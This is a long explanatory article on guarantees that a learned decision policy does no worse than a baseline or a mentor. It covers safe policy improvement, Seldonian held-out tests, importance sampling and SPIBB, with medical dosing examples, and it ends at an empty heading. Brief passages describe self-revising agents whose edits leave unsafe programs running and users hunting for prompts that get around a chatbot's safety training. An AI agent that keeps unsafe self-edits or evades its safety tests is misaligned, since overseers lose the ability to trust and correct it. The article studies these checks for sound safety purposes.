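# Guarantees of doing no worse than a baseline policy, and guarantees of being no less safe than a mentor

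## What it means to promise "no worse than" a trusted policy

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, acts, observes what follows, and adjusts how it acts to collect more of some measured reward. In many settings where people would like to use such a program, someone already makes the decisions tolerably well. For example, doctors dose drugs and engineers tune controllers. A program that takes over from them may do better or worse, and if it did worse in a hospital, people would find out late.

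Two lines of research aim to guarantee against that. Safe policy improvement starts from records of past decisions and computes a new decision rule that, with high probability, performs about as well as the old one or better. Work on pessimistic agents pairs a learning program with a human mentor and proves that the program will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, without being the first to do something drastic. Both guarantees are relative to a baseline and don't prove that a system is safe in absolute terms, so their value depends heavily on the old decision rule or the mentor.

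### A dosing rule as a decision problem

Loop diuretics make the body shed salt and water. Hospitals give them to patients with fluid in the lungs, but doctors vary a good deal in when they start and stop them. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan to derive a revised rule. The study contains all the vocabulary needed to describe the guarantees.

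The *state* is the information about the patient that the rule uses on a given day. Lee and colleagues used 243 features of the medical record to sort similar patient-days into 60 groups, so each state is one of 60 labels. The *action* is to give the drug that day or withhold it. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The study estimates the doctors' policy as the share of patient-days in each state on which they gave the drug. The *reward* is a score of zero on every day but the last, when it is +100 if the patient was discharged alive and −100 if the patient died.

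The *return* is the total reward over a stay, usually discounted by multiplying a reward that arrives t days later by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, explains that values near 1 favor long-term results such as survival, while values near 0 favor quick physiological improvement. Lee and colleagues chose 0.99, so survival recorded a week later counts for 93% of its undiscounted value.

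The *expected return* of a policy π, written J(π), is its return averaged over all patients and all the ways their illnesses could progress. If we ignore the small discount and write m for the death rate, J is 100(1 − m) − 100m, or 100 − 200m. In 2019, 6.2% of the patients in the study died, so the doctors' J is about 87.6. Raising J by one point means lowering mortality by half a percentage point.

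A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of the states, actions, rewards, discount and transition probabilities, which are the chances that a patient in state s who receives action a will be in state s′ tomorrow. "Markov" means we assume that tomorrow's state depends only on today's state and action, not on how the patient got there. This is a convenient assumption rather than a fact when the states are 60 clusters of patients. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that did much to define the field, Thomas (2015) warns that people often force real problems into MDPs, and that a proof that assumes an MDP doesn't account for the resulting error.

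### Learning from a log and learning on the job

Lee and colleagues worked only from a fixed log of the doctors' treatment decisions and what followed them. Because the doctors' policy produced the log, it is called the *behavior policy*. The log covers only the actions the doctors chose, so if they always gave the drug in some state, no computation on the log alone can determine what would have happened without it.

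A program that learns while acting can fill the gap by trying the other action, but it then runs the trial on a patient. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* describes how a program that learns insulin dosing by trial and error may chase short-term glucose readings and prescribe an overdose. With a mentor, the program can instead learn by handing over the decision, watching what the mentor does, and seeing the result.

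The revised diuretic rule leaves the decision to the doctors in 36 of the 60 states, recommends what most of them already do in 22, and departs from their usual practice in 2. For patients whose stays included those departures, Lee and colleagues estimate that mortality would fall from 3.8% to 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Nobody has used this policy, and a hospital would like to know what anyone can promise about it before applying it to the first patient.

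### The two promises

Safe policy improvement answers with an inequality, which *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) states for the true, unknown environment:

P[ J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

The *baseline* is the policy that serves as the standard, usually the behavior policy, as in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025). The *failure probability* δ is the chance that the guarantee does not hold, and the *slack* ζ is the loss of expected return that the guarantee allows. On the diuretic scale, a slack of one point would allow about 34 extra deaths among the 6,805 stays of 2019. With slack, a policy can therefore meet the guarantee without improving on the baseline, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. One variant, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous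 and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), lets the user set the minimum performance directly. Another, the older percentile criterion, takes the probability over the environments that remain plausible given the data.

The mentor guarantee has a different shape. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that keeps a large stock of *world-models*, hypotheses about how observations and rewards follow from the history of actions. It plans for the worst case among the models it finds most credible, and it sometimes defers to a mentor. Write V(h) for the *value* of a policy, its expected discounted reward from history h onward. The part of the guarantee that concerns performance is that, with probability 1,

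lim inf [ V_agent(h_t) − V_mentor(h_t) ] ≥ 0 as t → ∞

Any shortfall against the mentor tends to zero over time, and the agent may end up doing better than the mentor. The probability that the agent asks for help also tends to zero.

The other part concerns events that have never happened in the agent's lifetime. For any such event in a very broad class, a designer can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, it will never cause the event unless the mentor already has. The result is attractive mainly because nobody has to specify the event. A designer who could list every catastrophe in advance could simply forbid them.

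Safe policy improvement applies to a particular policy computed from a finite log, as soon as that policy is released. The mentor guarantee on reward holds only in the limit, so the agent could do worse than the mentor for a very long time without violating it. The improvement inequality constrains only average performance, so a new policy can satisfy it and still do something unprecedented. The mentor approach protects against unprecedented events, but the protection ends for each event once the mentor has caused it.

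### Two kinds of luck

The δ in safe policy improvement is a probability over the random data, so "95% safe" does not mean that a patient has a 95% chance of being fine. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues stress that the data are the only source of randomness in their own guarantees.

If a thousand hospitals, differing only in which patients happened to arrive, each ran the same method on its own log with δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 would adopt a policy that falls below the standard. The 95% probability describes the method rather than any one hospital's policy, which, once chosen, either meets the standard or fails it.

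δ bounds the chance that a method releases a bad policy, which is different from the chance that a released policy is bad. Thomas gives an example in which a method returns no policy with probability 1 − δ, and the user has set a standard so high that no policy can reach it. The method counts as safe because it errs with probability no greater than δ, yet every policy it releases is bad. In the thousand hospitals, 950 would receive nothing and 50 would receive a policy worse than they asked for.

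The other kind of luck comes after deployment, when one patient responds well to a dose and the next doesn't. Expected return averages over this variation. For example, one insulin rule might score 0 with every patient, while another scores 1 with 99 patients in 100 and −90 with the remaining one. The riskier rule has the higher average, 0.09, so it satisfies the improvement inequality even with zero slack. A larger log would reduce the uncertainty about the average, but it wouldn't prevent the harm to that one patient in 100.

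*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) distinguishes *parametric uncertainty*, about what the environment is like, from *internal uncertainty*, which is randomness within the environment, and addresses only the parametric kind. Other work addresses the spread of outcomes directly. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an insulin-dosing policy on data from 5,228 patients with a method that models the whole distribution of returns, reasoning that expected reward overlooks the uncertainty in how patients respond.

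When an agent learns from a mentor, luck in the data and luck in the outcomes can't be separated, because the agent's data come from the outcomes it experiences. The comparison of the agent's value with the mentor's still concerns average future reward, whereas the guarantee about unprecedented events concerns the probability that the agent ever causes such an event in its lifetime. The second guarantee is therefore more relevant to anyone worried about a single disaster.

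### Why settle for a baseline

In an unknown world, no learner can be guaranteed safe in absolute terms, without comparison to another policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing tells the learner beforehand which is which, so no algorithm can reliably choose the right one. The learner may miss the high reward by avoiding an unfamiliar action, or get stuck with the low reward by trying it.

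Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, so a learner can try everything and make up its losses. Plaut and colleagues call an irrecoverable error a *catastrophe*. Their example is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterward. Where catastrophes are possible, the missing information has to come from outside the learner. A policy with a track record is an easy way to supply it, because people have acted this way for years and we know roughly how it went.

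A trusted policy need not have a spotless record. One patient in sixteen died under the doctors' policy in 2019. But the patients will receive some treatment either way, so the alternative to the new rule is the old rule, which has risks too. Thomas's dissertation therefore counts a new treatment policy as safe if and only if there is a high-confidence guarantee that it is at least as good as the current one. This definition seems right for a hospital choosing between two rules, but it is much less reassuring where the current practice is reckless.

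There is also a statistical reason. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) compares how much data different goals require in a simple setting with several types of person and one yes-or-no treatment. In that setting, finding the best policy is strictly harder than finding one that beats a baseline of treating everybody or treating nobody. If the treatment makes almost no difference to some type of person, it takes a very large sample to establish whether it helps or harms them (halving the effect roughly quadruples the data needed). The best policy has to get that type right, whereas a policy that only has to beat the baseline can leave those people on the baseline with little loss.

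Bastani and colleagues add an even easier goal, which is to establish that some better policy exists without finding it. They prove that this can take substantially less data than finding one, under a natural restriction on the methods for finding an improvement. A hospital that knows only that a better policy exists has grounds to collect more records or run a trial, but not yet to change its policy.

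### Questions to put to any guarantee

1. *Compared with whom?* The baseline in the diuretic study is an average over many doctors, a composite that perhaps no single doctor follows. A mentor, for Cohen and Hutter as for Plaut and colleagues, may be far from optimal, and then the floor under the agent is low too.

2. *On what quantity?* It may be average return, or the occurrence of an event. It may also be a harm that the user defines, such as the prevalence of low blood sugar, which the *Preventing undesirable behavior* framework can constrain separately from the reward. In its reinforcement-learning form that constraint is still on an average.

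3. *From which starting point?* Laroche and colleagues measure return from a fixed initial state. Cohen and Hutter compare agent and mentor from wherever the agent has already got to, so an agent that has landed in hell can match its mentor perfectly, since no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues start both from the same state and let each go its own way.

4. *On what assumptions?* Using old data at all assumes that the world has stayed put. Thomas's example is a treatment to which bacteria have since become resistant: the log would make it look better than it now is. Cohen and Hutter can do without the Markov assumption, but they need the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, and in the general setting they cannot ensure that its calculations are feasible.

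5. *What happens when the evidence is too thin?* The method of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in force everywhere. Laroche and colleagues fall back more locally, copying the baseline's probability for any action that the log contains too rarely in a given state. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a learned policy decline to decide for some people, fills those gaps with the baseline, and requires a high-confidence test of the result before adoption. Cohen and Hutter's agent can ask its mentor. Deference does not always signal thin evidence, though: Lee and colleagues hand 36 states back to the doctors because neither action there seemed to affect the outcome much.

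## Testing a candidate policy before release: high-confidence policy improvement and Seldonian algorithms

The most direct way to keep a bad policy out of a hospital is to test it on records that played no part in designing it. High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this using only a log. The user chooses a minimum expected return, ρ₋, and the method releases a policy that falls short of it with probability at most δ. It has four steps:

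1. Split the log into a training part, with one fifth of the trajectories, and a test part with the rest. A *trajectory* is the record of one complete episode, such as one hospital stay.
2. Search the training part for a single candidate policy.
3. Estimate the candidate's expected return from the test part, and compute a lower bound on it that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

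The guarantee comes entirely from the test, so the test gets the larger share of the data, whereas most machine learning uses the bulk of the data for training. The search in step 2 can use any method, because a bad candidate will usually fail the test.

It still helps to search with the test in mind. The 2015 method picks the policy with the best predicted return among those it predicts will pass. If it predicts that none will pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted lower bound. With few trajectories, the search tends to find policies that look very good on the training part of the data and then fail the test. To limit this, the method can mix the candidate with the initial policy. In a half-and-half mixture, an action to which the initial policy gave probability 0.4 must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

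### Reweighting the log

The test part shows what happened under the doctors' policy, and the hospital wants to know what would happen under the candidate. *Importance sampling* bridges the gap by counting some stays more heavily than others. For a trajectory τ of T steps, with behavior policy π_b and candidate π_c, the weight is

w(τ) = [π_c(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_c(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

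and the estimate of the candidate's expected return is the average of w(τ) × R(τ) over the test trajectories, where R(τ) is the return. The probability of a stay also depends on how the illness progresses, but those transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio. The method therefore needs no model of the illness.

Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1. If we again ignore the discount in the diuretic problem, a survivor scores 1 and a patient who dies scores 0, so the doctors' expected return is 0.938, their survival rate in 2019. Here is an invented three-day stay:

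| Day | What the doctors did | Doctors' probability | Candidate's probability | Ratio | Weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gave the drug | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | gave the drug | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 3 | withheld it | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.7 |

If the patient lived, this stay contributes 2.7 to the average, because the candidate would make this sequence of decisions 2.7 times as often as the doctors did. A single stay can contribute more than 1, even though a survival rate can't exceed 1. Had the doctors given the drug on day 3, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.6 and the final weight 0.45. The doctors withhold the drug 40% of the time, so the average weight after day 3 is 0.4 × 2.7 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 1.35, the same as before day 3. Larger and smaller weights balance out this way at every step, so the estimate is unbiased.

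The calculation requires the behavior policy's action probabilities. A company that logged its own software's decisions knows these exactly, but the diuretic study had to estimate them, and any errors in those estimates carry over into the weights. Returns are never negative, so if the log lacks actions that the candidate would take, the missing stays add nothing and the candidate's estimated return is too low, which at least makes the test more likely to reject it.

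### Three lower bounds

An average of 0.96 on the test part doesn't prove that the candidate beats 0.938, because the average may be high by chance. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) had already given a way to compute a lower confidence bound on one policy's return from trajectories collected with other policies. The improvement method uses that bound or one of two approximate bounds.

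The first is a *concentration inequality*, a bound that holds for any distribution. Write X for the weighted returns, Y for the same values with everything above some cap c reduced to c, s² for the sample variance of Y, and n for the number of trajectories. The bound is

mean(Y) − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the real mean. The cap also stops a few very large weights from dominating the result. The method uses a twentieth of the values to choose the cap, c, and the rest to compute the bound.

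The second is Student's t-test, which takes the sample mean of X and subtracts a constant times its standard error. The constant is about 1.64 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. The test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. The third is a bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement and derives the bound from how much their means vary, with corrections for bias and skew.

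Only the concentration inequality is exact, meaning that its error rate stays below δ at every sample size. Thomas and colleagues call the method "safe" when it uses that bound and "semi-safe" when it uses either of the other two, which rely on reasonable but usually false assumptions. Even the exact bound assumes that the process that produced the log will not change.

An exact guarantee requires more data than an approximate one. Suppose the weighted returns in the test part average 0.96 with a standard deviation of 1, no value exceeds 10, and δ is 0.05. For the lower bound to exceed the doctors' 0.938, the t-test needs about 5,600 stays, while the concentration inequality, with c set to 10, needs about 22,400. A hospital with 10,000 test stays would therefore release the candidate if it used the t-test but not if it used the concentration inequality.

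Thomas and colleagues measured the difference on artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns. They computed 95% bounds in 100,000 trials at sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The concentration inequality's bounds never failed, so they were far more conservative than a 5% error rate requires. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout.

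They then tested the whole method on Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The exact version found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it mixed candidates with the initial policy. An incremental version that used the bootstrap found them with as few as 50. On Mountain Car, the method wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time with any of the bounds, when up to 5% was allowed. It accepted no policies wrongly on a small grid world or on an advertising problem built from a large company's data, although the advertising results average only ten trials.

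### Why long episodes are hard to evaluate

An importance weight is a product of ratios, one for each decision, so it varies more widely as the number of decisions grows. Suppose the doctors give the drug each day with probability 0.5, and the candidate policy chooses one of the two options, drug or no drug, with probability 0.9. Each day's ratio is then 1.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, and its square averages 1.64. Over T days the square of the weight averages 1.64^T, which is 4.4 for three days, 141 for ten and nearly 20,000 for twenty.

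The average weight is still 1, but hardly any stay has a weight near 1. In a typical twenty-day stay, the doctors choose the candidate's favorite action on ten days, and the weight is about 0.00004. They choose it every day in roughly one stay in a million, and the weight is then about 127,000. The estimate depends on stays that an ordinary log almost certainly doesn't contain.

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, set this problem against the drawback of the main alternative, which is to fit a model of the environment and compute the candidate's return inside it. A fitted model gives steadier estimates, but nobody can easily tell from the data how wrong it is, and a confidence bound that ignores the model's error isn't worth much. Their *doubly robust* estimator combines the two. It works backward from the end of the trajectory:

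V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × [r_t + γV_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here ρ_t is the ratio for step t alone, Q̂ is the model's prediction of the return after taking an action in a state, V̂ is that prediction averaged over the candidate's actions, and V_{t+1} is the same estimate for the rest of the trajectory. The weight now multiplies only the model's error, so the weighted term and its variance are small when the model is good. The estimate remains unbiased even when the model is bad, provided the model was fitted to separate data. The estimator reduces only the variance that comes from the randomness of the logged actions. If patients respond unpredictably to the same treatment, the variance can stay large even if Q̂ is perfect.

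Candidates that stay close to the behavior policy are easier to evaluate. In the 36 states where the revised diuretic rule leaves the decision to the doctors, the ratio is exactly 1 and adds no variance.

### Why the test data can serve only once

The failure probability δ applies to one test of one policy, chosen without looking at the test data. Thomas and colleagues explain that if a method tests two policies on the same data and releases either one that passes, its chance of a mistake can be as high as 2δ. If twenty policies that each fall just short of the baseline were tested at δ = 0.05 on separate data, the chance that at least one passes would be up to 64%. Searching through thousands of policies on the test data would be worse still, since the search would tend to pick the policy whose estimate was most inflated by noise. Jiang and Li point out that importance sampling also stops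 being unbiased if the policy depends on the samples used to evaluate it.

The incremental version of the 2015 method has this problem when it tests one candidate after another as data arrive. The original paper bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds by 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after twenty rounds, so a single release and a long series of releases need to be analyzed separately.

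A method can safely consider several candidates if it accounts for all of them in advance. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which concerns policies for clinical decisions, fixes a list of M policies and divides the total error allowance equally among all the tests on all of them. The bounds then hold for every listed policy at once, so the user may pick any that passes, even by comparing their performance on the same safety data. The list has to be final before anyone looks at the results, and adding a candidate after seeing others fail would require a new proof. Each severe case either receives a harmful action or doesn't, so the tests can use an exact binomial bound instead of a normal approximation.

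*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) includes a proof of why bounds need to hold jointly. An unsafe candidate can pass only if its true value lies below its lower bound. If the bounds hold for all candidates simultaneously with 95% probability, the chance that any unsafe candidate passes is at most 5%, and so is the chance that the method releases one. With a separate 95% bound for each candidate, the chance that some unsafe candidate passes can exceed 5%.

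### From a return figure to constraints written by the user

In the 2015 method, the baseline is a number, ρ₋. Nobody has to consult the doctors while the candidate is running, or copy their policy, but calculating the weights still requires their action probabilities. In the experiments, Thomas and colleagues set ρ₋ to an estimate of the initial policy's return. If that estimate is too low, a candidate's return can exceed ρ₋ and still be lower than that of the policy it replaces, which leaves a small gap in the guarantee as a comparison with current practice.

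With a single return figure, users also can't set a separate limit on a particular harm, such as low blood sugar. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) generalized the test to any harm that a user can write as a suitable function, and Thomas and colleagues published a fuller version in *Science* in 2019. They call the framework *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

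The user supplies one or more constraint functions g_i, each of which is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and a tolerance δ_i for each. A *solution* may be a policy or any other output of machine learning, such as a formula that predicts grades. The designer must then build an algorithm a that, when run on random data D, satisfies

P[ g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ_i for every i

and otherwise does as well as it can on its main objective. Choosing g = ρ₋ − J, where J is the expected return, gives back the 2015 test. The constraints hold one at a time: with two of them at δ = 0.05, the chance that both hold could be as low as 90%. A user who wants a joint guarantee must write the two harms into one constraint.

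The more usual way to discourage a harm is to subtract a penalty from the objective. Someone must then choose the size of the penalty, and the right size depends on facts about the data that the user typically doesn't have. A doctor can much more easily specify "at most a 5% chance of increasing low blood sugar". The algorithm's designer is then responsible for meeting that requirement, and can again use a held-out test. Algorithms that rely on approximations such as the t-test are called *quasi-Seldonian*, the counterpart of "semi-safe".

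### Predicting grades

One experiment in the 2019 paper used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. The paper defined the harm as a difference between the sexes in average prediction error. This allows an algorithm to predict higher grades for women if women do get higher grades, but not to overrate one sex and underrate the other. The constraint limited the difference to 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05.

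Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) overrated men relative to women by 0.27 or 0.28 points. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference to between 0.01 and 0.03, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall. Linear regression with a small penalty gave a difference of 0.26, and a penalty ten times larger reduced it to 0.04. A penalty can therefore come close to the quasi-Seldonian results if its size happens to be well chosen, but even the larger penalty broke the 0.05 limit more often than δ allows.

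The researchers trained on all students but one, predicted for the one left out, and repeated this for every student. These 43,303 runs share almost all their data, so they show that the method works on this dataset but are only a weak test of the 95% guarantee. A companion experiment tested the guarantee better by predicting whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness, with 250 trials at each amount of training data. The Seldonian algorithms violated their constraints in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often returned unfair classifiers when training data were scarce, even under definitions they were designed for.

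A simulation about job applicants shows most clearly how much data these guarantees can require. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed about 10,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, while the exact version, which used a concentration inequality, needed about 300,000.

### Dosing insulin

The reinforcement-learning experiment concerned a *bolus calculator*, a rule that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can push it low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. The experiment used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for pre-clinical animal trials, starting with one simulated adult. The constraint was that the new rule must not increase that person's average burden of low blood sugar, a measure that penalized dangerous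 lows especially heavily.

This algorithm starts with a short list of l alternatives to current practice and tests all of them on the whole log instead of splitting the data. It computes an upper bound on how well current practice does, and an alternative passes only if its lower bound reaches this upper bound. This closes the gap left by a rough estimate of ρ₋. Since there are l + 1 bounds, each gets a failure probability of δ/(l + 1). The algorithm works mainly when the user already has a few ideas about what might be better.

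The design also avoids the problem of long episodes. Each alternative is a probability distribution over dosing rules. The system draws one rule each day and follows it all day, so the day's importance weight is a single ratio regardless of the number of meals.

Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a change that increased low blood sugar, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. (The 2017 preprint had reported three to six months.) A comparison algorithm without the constraint often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalized it. Zero failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The result is good evidence that the test works in a simulator, but according to the paper, neither algorithm is meant for direct use in patients.

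### When the answer is "No Solution Found"

A Seldonian algorithm can decline to return a solution, and the framework defines this as acceptable. Without this option, no algorithm could meet its constraints when data are scarce. But an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" also satisfies every constraint, so we learn little from a safety record unless we also know how often the algorithm returned a solution.

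The answer can result from scarce data or from constraints that can't all be met. In the applicant simulation, for example, no linear formula can give both groups similar average predictions and similar average errors. The answer is the same in either case, so the user can't tell from it whether to collect more data or relax a constraint.

Rejecting a candidate that fails the test requires a policy to fall back on. The 2019 paper addresses cases where an existing policy stays in force, and acknowledges that the framework may not suit applications where somebody must choose a new solution regardless. Falling back is also only as safe as the existing policy.

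*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with agents that repeatedly revise their own programs. It examines 432 pools, each containing the current program and two proposed edits, and tests every program on 24 probes. In 25 pools, no program passed. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one running in 14 of these and an otherwise incorrect one in the other 11, while going back to the original program gave a correct one in all 25. The 14 unsafe cases came from three lines of descent, so they aren't 14 independent failures. Still, it seems sensible to respond to a failed test by returning to the last policy that someone had good reason to trust, which may not be the most recent one.

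### Harms that nobody wrote down

The obvious objection is that the user must be able to specify the harm and measure it. Thomas and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying that the framework does not address undesirable behavior the user never considered and does not give machines anything like human values.

Their reply to the rest is that the user only has to recognize harm in a record of what happened, for instance by scoring a day −1 if something bad occurred and 0 if not. The algorithm then works out from the data which policies make such days more common, so the user doesn't have to say which policies cause harm, or how often. This is a fair answer for something like low blood sugar, which a doctor can identify from a glucose trace. It doesn't help with harms that appear after the records end or that nobody recorded.

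It also does little for harms that are absent from the log because they are rare. Suppose a user writes a constraint against a disaster that never happened in the logged data. Every score is then 0, so the sample standard deviation is 0 and the t-test gives bounds of exactly 0 for current practice and for every alternative. Under the algorithm's published pseudocode, any alternative whose actions appear in the log at all would pass that constraint. With an exact bound, which keeps some margin for unseen events, the algorithm would reject these alternatives. Missing rare large values makes the t-test too lenient about harms, although it makes the test too cautious about returns.

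### Safety tests for language models, and an alternative to pass or fail

Researchers have since applied the held-out test to language models. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use separate judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness to train two scoring models, one for reward and one for cost. They then fine-tune the language model for reward while limiting a deliberately inflated estimate of its cost, so that the model has a good chance of passing the later safety test. For that test, they score its answers to held-out prompts, use a t-test to compute an upper bound on the average cost, and return "No Solution Found" if the bound is too high.

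This test needs no importance weights. The new model can answer the held-out prompts and the cost model can score the answers, so the variance doesn't grow sharply with answer length. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be giving patients the drug to test the rule. But the test measures a learned score instead of observed harm. The cost model learns only from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to every score would fit those comparisons equally well, so a threshold of zero has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF, the earlier method on which this one builds, included extra training terms that pushed the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out.

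Thirty trials with δ = 0.1 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters produced no failures. If the true failure rate were 10%, that would happen about 4% of the time, so the result only just supports the promised limit of 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials show that the training produces models with low cost scores, but not that the test can catch a bad one.

In a single trial at five cost thresholds, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. When GPT-4 compared their answers to 100 new prompts for harmlessness, it preferred the new method's in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29. The guarantee also assumes that the prompts users send will resemble those in the test, which is doubtful for a public chatbot, because some users will look for prompts that get around its training.

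A pass-or-fail test rejects a candidate policy outright even when it is only slightly too risky. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far the new policy may depart from a safe one. It caps the probability of each action at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Raising β moves the result from the safe policy to the new one. The method starts with a small β and raises it as long as the estimated rate of violations stays within the user's tolerance α. The estimate reweights data from the safe policy and allows for one worst-case future observation. If even the smallest β is too risky, the safe policy stays in use.

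Because the proof covers this search, the method doesn't need a separate test set to correct for it. But the guarantee is weaker in another way, because it limits only the average violation rate over random draws of the data. The limit is α plus a term that grows with how much the chosen β would shift if one observation changed. With α = 0.1, and leaving that term aside, a method could meet the guarantee while producing a harmless policy from 90% of datasets and a policy that always violates the constraint from the other 10%. A Seldonian constraint on the same violation rate, with δ = 0.05, would forbid that.

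In exchange, the method is less cautious. When Prinster and colleagues used a related procedure to filter false claims out of medical answers, it kept at least as many true claims as a high-probability method, and often many more. In a simulated search for useful biological sequences, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible. Tolerances above 0.6 reduced the number of infeasible proposals and slightly improved the results, but they would be too high for a hospital to accept. The proof assumes exact importance weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations.

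## Copying the baseline where data are thin: SPIBB and its successors

A held-out test accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, so one bad guess in a single state can keep a hospital from using the improvements in all the others. Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), instead copies the baseline only for those actions in each state that have too few examples in the log. It has become one of the most common ways to improve a policy safely when the number of states is limited.

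### From plausible environments to counts

SPIBB starts from the *percentile criterion*. Many environments could have produced the same log, some more probably than others. The criterion selects the policy with the highest average return across these environments, provided that the environments in which the policy falls more than ζ below the baseline have a total probability of at most δ. Computing this policy is intractable, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) sought the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline, but that problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time.

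Laroche and colleagues settle for less. They fit one model to the log, in which the chance of moving from one state to another after an action is simply the share of times that this happened. They then look for the policy with the highest return in that model, but they restrict the search:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log.
2. Mark every pair that occurs fewer than N∧ times, where N∧ is a threshold chosen by the user.
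3. For each marked pair, fix the new policy's probability at the baseline's.
4. In each state, give the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated return.
5. Recompute the estimated returns under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning leaves out steps 2 and 3. An action that someone tried only once, and that succeeded by luck, then looks certain to succeed, so the optimizer chooses it every time.

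### One state with four actions

Suppose the log contains 50 visits to some state, and N∧ is 12. The probabilities and estimated returns below come from an example by Laroche and colleagues, and the counts are invented to match.

| Action | Times in log | Estimated return | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
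| 4 | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

SPIBB keeps the baseline's probabilities for actions 1 and 4, because each occurred fewer than 12 times. It assigns the remaining 0.7 of the probability to action 3, the better of the two well-observed actions. The estimated return in this state rises from 2.6 to 3.0. An unrestricted optimizer would always choose action 4, for an estimated return of 4 based on ten observations.

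Copying the baseline also preserves its rare mistakes. If action 1 is an error that doctors make one time in ten, the new policy will make it just as often. The relaxed variant in the last column can lower a rare action's probability but can't raise it. Here it drops action 1, and the estimated return rises to 3.2. Laroche and colleagues proved a guarantee for SPIBB but not for the relaxed variant.

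### What the theorem guarantees

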